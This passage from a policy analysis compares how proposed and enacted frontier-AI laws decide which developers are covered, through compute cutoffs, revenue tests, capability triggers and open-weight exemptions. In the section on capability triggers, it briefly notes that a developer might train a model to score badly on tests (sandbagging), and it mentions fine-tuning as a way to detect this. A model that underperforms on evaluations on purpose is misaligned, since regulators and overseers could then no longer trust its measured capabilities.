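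OpenAI says that its plan should avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups" and should not lock today's industry structure into law. Khan replies that OpenAI asserts this protection without saying how it would work. Audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier, Khan argues, and nobody can tell whether the plan protects innovation or entrenches incumbents until someone specifies the threshold and who pays. The concern about startups is supported by the fact that a fixed audit cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, it would take 5 per cent of Larch's revenue, 0.4 per cent for a company at the $500 million line, and 0.02 per cent for one earning $10 billion.

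Covering more models can also mean that more are released without an evaluation. OpenAI would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Suppose the threshold covers 30 models a year and CAISI can evaluate 12 on time. The other 18 could be released unevaluated, and they may include some of the most dangerous unless CAISI can choose which models to evaluate first. If the threshold covered only ten models, CAISI could evaluate them all on time. Khan would prefer to give CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. Even after finishing an evaluation, CAISI could only recommend changes, because OpenAI doesn't want it to approve or block releases.

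Being outside the threshold could also hurt a startup. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a "recognized safety evaluation". A developer exempt from the compulsory evaluation would still need one to sell to the government, and Khan warns that the ban could in effect limit agencies to a short list of incumbents.

OpenAI describes its recommendations as guiding principles and expects policymakers, industry and technical experts to work out the details. That is reasonable for a nine-page document, and setting figures too early might have done harm. But OpenAI would be covered on any plausible reading, so it loses nothing by leaving the threshold undefined, while companies that could fall on either side of it have something at stake.

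### Microsoft's optional test and Anthropic's possible later one

Microsoft's paper proposed raising the EU's compute cutoff to 10^26 and offering a capability test as an "optional alternative" to compute. It did not specify who would choose between the two tests. If the developer chose, the option could only shrink the law's coverage. A company with a weak model above the cutoff would pick the capability test, and a company with a strong model below the cutoff would pick compute, so the law would cover only models that met both tests. If the Commission chose, it could also use the capability test to add models.

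Microsoft was more specific about modified models. A draft of the EU's code of practice let companies skip some safety work for a "safely derived model", a modified version of a model whose developer had already completed that work. One condition was that the new version score no higher than the original on every leading test of general capability, within a negligible margin of error. Microsoft wanted it to be enough to score no higher in a "majority of relevant categories", and suggested six:

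- general reasoning and knowledge
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- spatial understanding, including of images and video
- reasoning over long inputs
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Because a majority of six is four, a modified model could improve by any amount in both software engineering and the combined category of autonomy, planning and tool use, and still meet the condition if it stayed the same in the other four. Those are the two capabilities a model most needs to carry out a cyberattack. The draft's other conditions, which Microsoft did not ask to remove, might still have excluded such a model. One was that the developer should not aim for or reasonably expect a rise in general capabilities.

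The objection to the draft still had merit, because under a rule that counts every test, one false result is enough to make a new model appear more capable. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing the new one ahead, the chance that at least one test does so is 64 per cent. Averaging the tests within each category and then requiring no real gain in any category would remove much of the noise while still catching a large gain in hacking skill.

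Anthropic has left a capability threshold for later, and it is worried about models that a compute cutoff would miss. Microsoft acknowledged that danger too, but most of what it asked for would have exempted models that the cutoff covers. A capability test extends the law to efficient models below the compute cutoff if meeting either test is enough for coverage, but it exempts weak models above the cutoff if a model must meet both.

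### "Covered frontier models" under the 2026 order

The US government also has a capability trigger, though it belongs to an officially voluntary scheme. Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that this lets the same official set the standard and decide which models meet it.

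The order gives no public definition beyond the subject of the tests. Taken literally, the order would leave out a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Officials went over the framework for carrying out the order with Meta and other companies on 4 August, but the administration declined to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, people briefed on the meetings said that a model is covered only if it is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or national security risks, though the latter could include biological risks. The closed-source condition is unrelated to capability and excludes open-weight models however dangerous they are. The people briefed expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

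Five weeks later, on 9 September, a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". That may be enough for a company that meets officials every month, but it gives others little to go on. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that nobody has a great understanding of what will put a model "in the penalty box". In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed the choice of covered models as an unanswered question in *The Many Open Questions*.

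A secret threshold makes the circularity worse, because a developer can't run a classified test on its own model. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but a company has to suspect that its model is close before it asks. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers wouldn't know whether the order covered the model they were training. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a compute or capability screen that officials update. This screen would work like the low first cutoff described above, and it wouldn't help attackers learn what the tests contain.

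The uncertainty matters more if the scheme is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress argues that it is, because the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies by their spending, thinks that the classified process raises this risk and that mostly open testing by a civilian agency would reduce it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Even CAISI's openness was in doubt that month. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing the findings of its frontier model tests.

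### Who would be covered and who would write the tests

A capability trigger mainly extends coverage to developers who get strong results from little compute, as DeepSeek did with V3 and with the small model it distilled from R1. The Center for Data Innovation lists other methods besides distillation, including quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Both can make a cheaper model that keeps much of the original's ability. Under a capability trigger, coverage would depend on a model's results, whichever method produced it. That would suit a company that spends heavily on very large training runs, since rivals that spend less would take on the same duties.

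A capability trigger would exempt developers whose large models can't do what the trigger specifies. This gives developers a reason to make models safer, which a compute cutoff does not. A biological trigger, for example, could reward the Arc Institute for keeping human viruses out of Evo 2's training data. The same incentive can lead a developer to train a model to do badly on the tests, as a reader of Mowshowitz's post feared. Testers can look for hidden ability by first fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, though this makes every test more expensive.

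Which companies a capability trigger covers depends heavily on who designs the tests. A trigger based on hacking ability covers companies whose models write good code, while one based on biology covers a different group. If testers leave a company's safeguards switched on, developers that host their own models will tend to score as safer than those whose users can remove the safeguards. This may reflect a real difference in risk, but it also helps OpenAI, which wants agencies to evaluate systems "as deployed". A company that helps write a test also learns early what will count and can prepare for it.

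Khan considers this a more lasting source of influence than anything else in OpenAI's plan, including the statute, because whoever defines the benchmark for a danger defines what counts as dangerous. CAISI would formally author the methods for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, but it would write them with the frontier developers and use measurements those companies supply. Something similar has already happened with the White House framework. Companies sent back changes to a draft before the August meeting, Axios reported, while those without an invitation had no say.

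Khan accepts that excluding the developers would not work either, since they employ most of the people who know how to test these models. The proposed safeguards are published methods, independent validation, and final authorship by the public body. If a benchmark is classified, its methods cannot be published, and only people with clearances can validate it.

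## Open-weight models and the exemptions proposed for them

Some coverage thresholds depend on how a developer releases a model as well as its size, cost or abilities. People briefed on the August 2026 White House framework said it applies only to closed-source models, so a company could take a model out of the scheme by publishing its weights. California and Illinois make no exception for open-weight models. Companies have lobbied in Brussels and Washington over how open-weight models are treated, but the largest joint appeal, a July 2026 letter with more than 200 signatories, includes no request for an exemption.

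### Exemption, lighter duties or equal duties

A law can exempt open-weight models, give their developers fewer duties, or treat them like any other models. The closed-source condition in the White House framework fully exempts open-weight models. A developer that expects its model to do badly in a government test therefore has an incentive to avoid the test by publishing the weights, the only kind of release it can't undo.

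The EU exempts some open models from some duties. California applies the same duties to open and closed models. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the definition of a frontier model doesn't mention openness, and deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a newsletter post by a researcher who campaigns for American open models, notes that Biden's order also treated open and closed models alike.

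Neither Anthropic's 2026 framework nor OpenAI's blueprint contains a carve-out for open-weight models. But equal duties on paper can still be unequal burdens.

### Duties after the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read requests, refuse some of them, suspend users and switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these controls over their copies. It can remove the weights from the website that hosts them, but existing copies will keep working and their owners can upload them elsewhere.

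The clearest example is Anthropic's proposal to let a government agency, in extreme cases, require developers to restrict access to models they have already deployed. An open-weight developer couldn't comply, though a closed one could do so within hours. The agency could also bar a developer from deploying further covered models until the developer "corrects the violations". If the violation is that a published model is too dangerous, there may be no way to correct it, and the ban could last indefinitely. The EU has a similar problem, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to recall a model from the market.

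Tracking modified copies is nearly as hard. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives back to that model. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, qualifies this duty with "to the extent reasonably possible". Little tracing may be possible once thousands of strangers have altered and renamed a model.

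Two equally capable models can also receive different safety assessments if only one has open weights. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if an evaluator found that a developer's models, as deployed and with their safeguards active, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The developer of a closed model can cite a filter that blocks most requests for help with weapons, but if an open-weight developer publishes the same filter, users can delete it. The open model would deserve its worse assessment, and the heavier burden that follows, because it poses a greater risk.

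Other duties are less demanding for developers of open-weight models. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a company that can't see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents. SB 53 and OpenAI's blueprint both address the security of "unreleased" weights, so those provisions stop applying to a model's weights when the developer publishes them.

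Revenue tests can also favour open developers. If a company gives its model away and other firms earn $900 million by hosting it, the company may have little AI-derived revenue. Anthropic's rule, which has no exemption for open-weight models, would then cover the company only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A closed rival that earned the same $900 million by selling access would meet the revenue test.

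### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's exemption applies to general-purpose models that don't pose systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and offer the model under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's guidelines explain which duties the exemption removes.

| Duty | Qualifying open model, no systemic risk | Other model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
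|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for officials | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

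The Commission says the exemption is justified partly because open models contribute to research and the economy, and partly because their developers already publish information about them. The copyright duties remain because the published weights reveal little about what text the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright owners' wishes.

A model classed as posing systemic risk loses the whole exemption, even if its licence is fully open. The developer of Llama 3.1 405B therefore has both the ordinary duties and the additional ones for systemic risk. Because of this rule, a small increase in compute can affect an open developer more than a closed one. At 9 × 10^24 operations, an open developer needs only the copyright policy and the training summary, but at 1.1 × 10^25 it must meet every duty in the table.

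A model below the cutoff qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission says that a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution, or requires a company to seek further permission once it has more than a certain number of users. Developers may still require credit and add proportionate safety terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

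Charging money can also end the exemption. A developer loses it by letting academics use a model free while charging businesses, or by making users buy support to get access. The same applies if the model is available only on the developer's own website and the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data usually counts as payment too. Selling optional extras doesn't end the exemption, so a developer can publish free weights and sell a premium version alongside them.

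### What Microsoft asked for on licences and money

In June 2025, before the Commission settled these rules, Microsoft asked for a narrow definition of monetisation. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposed counting only revenue that the original developer earns from uses outside the open-source licence. Revenue from uses the licence permits, including paid hosting and fine-tuning, would not count.

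This would have helped developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which publish weights and also charge for access to models on their own servers. It would also have helped Microsoft, because its cloud business charges to host other companies' open models and benefits when more are available. It would not have helped a developer that sells commercial licences to a model it gives to researchers, as Mistral did with its coding model Codestral in 2024. The final guidelines adopted most of what Microsoft wanted on optional services, but kept advertising, personal data and compulsory support in the definition.

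Microsoft also asked the Commission to recognise licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Microsoft gave MIT and Apache as examples of licences that should qualify, and Llama 4's licence and RAIL as examples that shouldn't. RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licenses, a family that allows broad use but forbids specific purposes.

| Licence | Examples of models | Effect of Microsoft's request |
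|---|---|---|
| MIT | Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 | Recognised |
| Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, Mistral Small 3 | Recognised |
| Llama 4 licence | Meta's Scout and Maverick | Excluded |
| RAIL | BLOOM, from the BigScience research project | Excluded |

The request therefore favoured Microsoft's own small models and excluded Meta's, but it had a sound basis. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires a separate agreement from any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, and the Commission later ruled out this kind of condition. The licence for Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-72B has a similar clause at 100 million users, so one model in a family can qualify for the exemption while another does not.

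The case for excluding RAIL licences from the exemption is weaker. Their bans on harmful uses somewhat resemble the safety terms that the Commission allows, so a RAIL licence might qualify if its restrictions were narrow enough. Excluding all RAIL licences would also give developers a reason to drop those bans. None of this affects models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which lose the exemption under any licence.

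### Who answers for a startup's modified copy

Microsoft also asked the Commission to let a developer and the platform hosting its model agree by contract which of them counts as the model's provider, the EU's term for the company that carries the duties. Under the final guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone else modifies the model, because the new version has two makers.

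The table shows whether a startup would take on a developer's duties if it downloaded an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuned it and offered the result to the public in California and Europe. The model's original training cost more than $100 million. The table uses the earlier mid-range estimate of $25 million for 10^25 operations.

| Compute the startup adds | Approximate cost | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU, original compute known | EU, original compute unknown |
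|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $250,000 | No | No | No | No |
| 10^25 | $25 million | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 | $100 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | $200 million | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 left most of the responsibility with the original developer. The startup would have become a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor a "covered model derivative" would cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and it could not release a model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The developer also had to be able to shut down its model, but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that this duty excluded copies outside the developer's control.

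The definition of a derivative includes unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, but it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it would exclude a copy of Llama 2 whose refusals were removed by the $200 procedure, unless somebody also combined that copy with other software. The summary describes derivatives more simply as copies or modified versions. Even under the literal reading, the original developer had to test whether others could alter its model in ways that might cause critical harm. That duty would have been demanding for Meta, since its testers would have had to anticipate what other people might do with the weights.

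SB 53's wording on fine-tuning is much like the Illinois act's, and it leaves unclear whether the original model's compute counts toward a small firm's total. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative. But California's definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the cutoff. On the most natural reading, the startup has to use more than 10^26 operations itself, so it isn't a frontier developer in any of the rows above. The original developer would still have to consider catastrophic risks from deploying its model, which should include risks from foreseeable modifications, but nobody would have to publish an assessment of the startup's copy.

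The EU makes a company that modifies a model responsible once the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations in this case. If the startup doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the systemic-risk cutoff, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a twentieth as much. An original developer that publishes its weights but keeps its training data secret can therefore make its customers responsible sooner. The startup has to document only its own changes, but it must also notify the Commission, because a modified version of a model that poses systemic risk poses systemic risk too.

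Holding the original developer responsible for every copy of a model discourages it from publishing the model, while holding the modifier responsible puts duties on people who may lack the skill or money to test a frontier model. SB 53 largely avoids both problems by imposing few duties on anyone for modified copies, but this leaves the cheapest way to make a dangerous model unsupervised.

### The open letter of July 2026

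Microsoft hosts the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is dated 24 July. It began with 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI was among the 32 signatories listed the next day (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), and Google joined over the weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The August list includes Amazon, SpaceX, Mistral and Cohere, but not Apple, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

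The count overstates the number of independent signatories. The Chinese commentary *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (Huxiu, 2026) notes that the American Innovators Network signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investors that led its creation. Microsoft signed alongside its subsidiary GitHub, and IBM alongside Red Hat.

Two events prompted the letter. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Three days before the letter, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of taking the results of American closed models. According to Huxiu, he raised sanctions, export restrictions and making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The letter never mentions China. Huxiu's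 writer thought the signatories were protecting themselves, since many American startups rely on cheap Chinese models and would otherwise have to buy from expensive closed suppliers.

The letter opposes "premature restrictions on open models" and says that prohibiting open weights is the wrong response to their risks. It asks for public investment in computing and shared training resources, and for narrow legal remedies against unlawful distillation. It doesn't ask to exempt open-weight models from a law that covers closed ones, and it proposes no coverage threshold, so a signatory could support SB 53 without contradicting the letter. OpenAI signed less than two months after proposing mandatory evaluations that had no exemption for open-weight models and could not have blocked a release.

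However, people can disagree about what counts as "premature". A rule that forbids the release of any model that fails a safety test could keep the most capable open-weight models off the market, even though it does not ban open weights. The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting for harm before acting, it conflicts with testing models before release.

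Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that some observers had accused the company of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones.

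### Security and competition

Amodei starts his security argument by noting that it is hard to build lasting safeguards into an open-weight model or monitor its use, and that nobody can withdraw it after release. The letter concedes most of this, but replies that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. It adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure, because thieves could steal them or they could fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

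This reply works better for some dangers than for others. A bank can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company. In biology, Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence could take years. The comparison with open-source software also has limits. Huxiu's writer observes that people can't read weights the way they read source code, so outsiders have to rely on testing. If they find a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

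These points count against a full exemption for the most capable open models. They also suggest putting the important duties before release, when the developer can still decide against it. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends basing regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. That advice is consistent with requiring tests before publication, but not with requiring developers to monitor downloaded copies.

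The competition argument for an exemption is that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or depending on one supplier. Open models also put pressure on closed developers' prices. Heavy regulatory duties could lead a company to keep its next model closed, which would hurt everyone who would have built on it, including those the law doesn't cover. But the letter also predicts that organisations will use efficient, specialised models for most tasks. Many of those fall below the compute cutoffs anyway, so the argument for a further exemption mainly concerns open models near the frontier.

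Each side's position fits its commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft and Amazon rent them out, so all three gain when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to free ones. Amodei says protection from competition has never been his goal, and his proposal would subject Anthropic's models to testing too, but the company already does much of that testing.

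### Chinese models on American computers

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model and does not require that person to be in California or the United States. Its text could therefore cover a Chinese developer whose weights Californians download. Enforcing it would be harder if the company had no office, staff or assets in the United States, and a court might not accept that a free download gave California jurisdiction.

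The thresholds may exclude such a company before any open-weight exemption applies. Training Kimi K2 took about a thirtieth of the compute needed to cross California's cutoff. Anthropic's proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations would cover more Chinese models, but the proposal's financial tests could still exclude developers with budgets as small as Z.ai's.

American officials have more control over American users than over Chinese developers. OpenAI wants to ban federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems and from buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. The ban would directly affect an American startup that sold the government a product built on a Chinese model, but would affect the model's developer only indirectly. Open weights make the ban easier to apply, because government testers can download a model and evaluate it without its developer's cooperation.

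Amodei argues that a ban on business use would do less for safety, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He argues that it would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He prefers to limit China's access to advanced chips and to act against large-scale distillation, which would slow the training of models beyond the reach of US law. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it.

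Until then, equal duties for open and closed models would bind American open developers much more firmly than Chinese ones. Interconnects reported in 2025 that most startups using open models already built on Alibaba's Qwen. If regulation delayed an American open model by several months, some of its users would probably choose a Chinese one, and the risk would remain. This is the best argument from competition for lighter duties, but it applies only where the Chinese model is about as capable, because a much more capable American model would add a danger that the Chinese one doesn't.

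The EU claims jurisdiction over any company that supplies a model to its market, wherever the company is based. But a Chinese developer whose model qualifies for the open-source exemption and falls below the systemic-risk cutoff doesn't have to appoint a European representative, so officials may have nobody in Europe to contact. If a developer clearly forbids the distribution and use of its model in the EU, and an American startup builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission treats the startup as the model's provider.

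## Anthropic's 2026 draft bill and the objection that it would reach startups

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had turned its June framework into a draft federal bill and was circulating it privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on Friday 16 October. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser, warned that the bill would hurt startups, while safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Whether Sacks is right depends mainly on whether the bill uses compute alone to decide which developers it covers, and whether anyone could change the compute threshold later.

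### What the draft covers

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Safety advocates objected that Commerce would have to prove its case to a federal court that owed it no deference. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this requirement could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

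Those harm figures determine when a court may block a model, not which developers need an evaluator. The reported coverage threshold is 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes the draft as classifying models above that level as frontier systems.

It is less clear whether the draft combines the compute figure with a financial test. Quartz (2026) had reported the same compute figure when Anthropic published its framework in June. That framework covered only developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A financial test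 therefore probably carried over, but Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. The press accounts don't settle the question, since 24/7 Wall St. gives only the compute figure and Hashim's close reading deals with evaluators, blocking and the override of state laws.

A third possibility is that the bill would have two tiers, as California law does. The draft takes its harm figures from that law, and a passage that Hashim quotes refers to "the frontier developer", California's term for the lower tier, which has no revenue test. A bill with this structure could put light duties on every developer above the 10^25 compute threshold and require evaluators only for large companies. Sacks's objection would be strongest against a test of compute alone, weaker against two tiers, and weakest against the June rule.

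### What Anthropic confirmed and what it revised

Cimino confirmed that the draft was Anthropic's and said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. He promised to revise the wording on preemption (the override of state law) to make clear that states would keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the harm figures. He defended the draft's balance on blocking but invited further discussion.

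None of this changes which developers the bill would cover. Mowshowitz groups the criticisms Cimino answered under preemption, model blocking, risk thresholds and updates. Stanciuc also describes the promised rewrite as a change to the preemption wording. Anthropic does not appear to have revised the 10^25 figure, and Sacks was still objecting to it six weeks later.

By then Anthropic was asking for heavier duties. On 30 November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the essay's legal principles. Developers would assess frontier models when training or internal use begins, evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Amodei prefers capability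 thresholds to compute caps for deciding when to slow a developer down. A compute cutoff could still serve as the first filter for the separate question of which developers are covered.

### Sacks's case

In a post on 17 October, Sacks said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Amodei's essay appeared, he argued that the leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He added that companies with more money could absorb the costs more easily, which would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

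The ratio is about right. The largest publicly known training run used about 50 times as much compute as the cutoff, and undisclosed runs may be larger. The gap has grown since 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 used only about twice the EU's new cutoff of 10^25 operations.

But if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a hundredfold gap in compute puts a developer only about three years behind the leaders. If better training methods also still halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a model trained with 10^25 operations today would perform like one trained with about 2 × 10^26 three years ago. So the cutoff is low compared with the compute today's leaders use, but it may not be low compared with the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Sacks's argument addresses only the first comparison.

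Saying the bill would reach "most of Silicon Valley" is a much bigger claim than saying it would reach some startups. Most startups there rent access to another company's model or adapt one, and never train a large model themselves. The median forecast is that 165 models worldwide will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, by a smaller number of developers. Inflection, the startup on Epoch AI's list of developers above that threshold, had raised more than $1 billion.

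The claim would be much more plausible if the bill added a base model's compute to that of anyone who adapts it. A five-person company that fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then cross the cutoff as soon as it began training. A financial test would exempt that company, as would a rule that counted only the operations it performed itself. For most startups, how the bill treats modified models matters more than whether the cutoff is 10^25 or 10^26.

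### Who else made the case, and the replies

Sacks had accused Anthropic of harming startups well before the draft existed. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he claimed the company had a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him blaming Anthropic for state laws "damaging the startup ecosystem". Those laws set a cutoff of 10^26 or placed heavier duties on companies with large revenues, so a higher threshold had not removed his objection.

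The same is true of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2024 it campaigned against California's SB 1047, whose compute cutoff was ten times that of Anthropic's draft. It published a discussion with its partner Anjney Midha on what the compute threshold would mean for startups, and warned that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities could go to jail for perjury. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz both invest in startups, so they gain if those companies have fewer legal duties. Midha also sat on the board of Mistral, which has trained models using more than 10^25 operations.

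The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, industry groups that represent large companies as well as small ones, also opposed SB 53 in 2025. To meet opponents' concerns, California's legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped a rule that would have required independent audits from 2030, but they did not change the compute threshold.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the 2025 accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the law's exemptions for smaller companies, which it thought less likely to develop powerful models. In August 2026 Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei told another critic that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down (Fortune, 2026).

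That reply doesn't address the figure. Anthropic's best answer is the June rule, because a company that wanted to burden startups would be unlikely to exempt those with modest revenue and research budgets. The accusation of regulatory capture is much weaker if the draft contains the same test, but if the test is missing, Anthropic has dropped the part of its framework that answered Sacks.

Sacks's alternative would reach startups as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, and notes that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability normally has no compute cutoff, so a startup with a small model can face a claim too. Apart from insurance, liability costs a careful company little until something goes wrong. But a startup with $20 million in assets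 can't pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters Google. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, according to Parekh, and would not let compliance with safety rules shield a developer from liability.

### A startup over five years

An invented startup, Hawthorn, shows how much the form of the rule matters. The example makes these assumptions:

- Hawthorn's largest model takes 3 × 10^24 operations in 2027, and each year's model takes four times as many as the last.
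- It earns $10 million from AI in 2027, and its revenue triples every year.
- A run of 10^25 operations costs $25.3 million in 2026, and the price falls as chips improve by 49 per cent a year. Hawthorn's AI research spending is six times the cost of its largest run.
- The largest run in the world takes 10^27 operations at the end of 2026, the figure Sacks uses, and grows fivefold a year.

The table compares a fixed cutoff of 10^25, the June rule, and a cutoff that an agency resets every January to a tenth of the largest training run.

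| Year | Hawthorn's largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | Over 10^25? | Covered by June rule? | Over the updated line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.0 × 10^24 | $10 million | $31 million | No | No | No (line at 10^26) |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $30 million | $82 million | Yes | No | No (5 × 10^26) |
| 2029 | 4.8 × 10^25 | $90 million | $220 million | Yes | No | No (2.5 × 10^27) |
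| 2030 | 1.9 × 10^26 | $270 million | $590 million | Yes | No | No (1.3 × 10^28) |
| 2031 | 7.7 × 10^26 | $810 million | $1.6 billion | Yes | Yes | No (6.3 × 10^28) |

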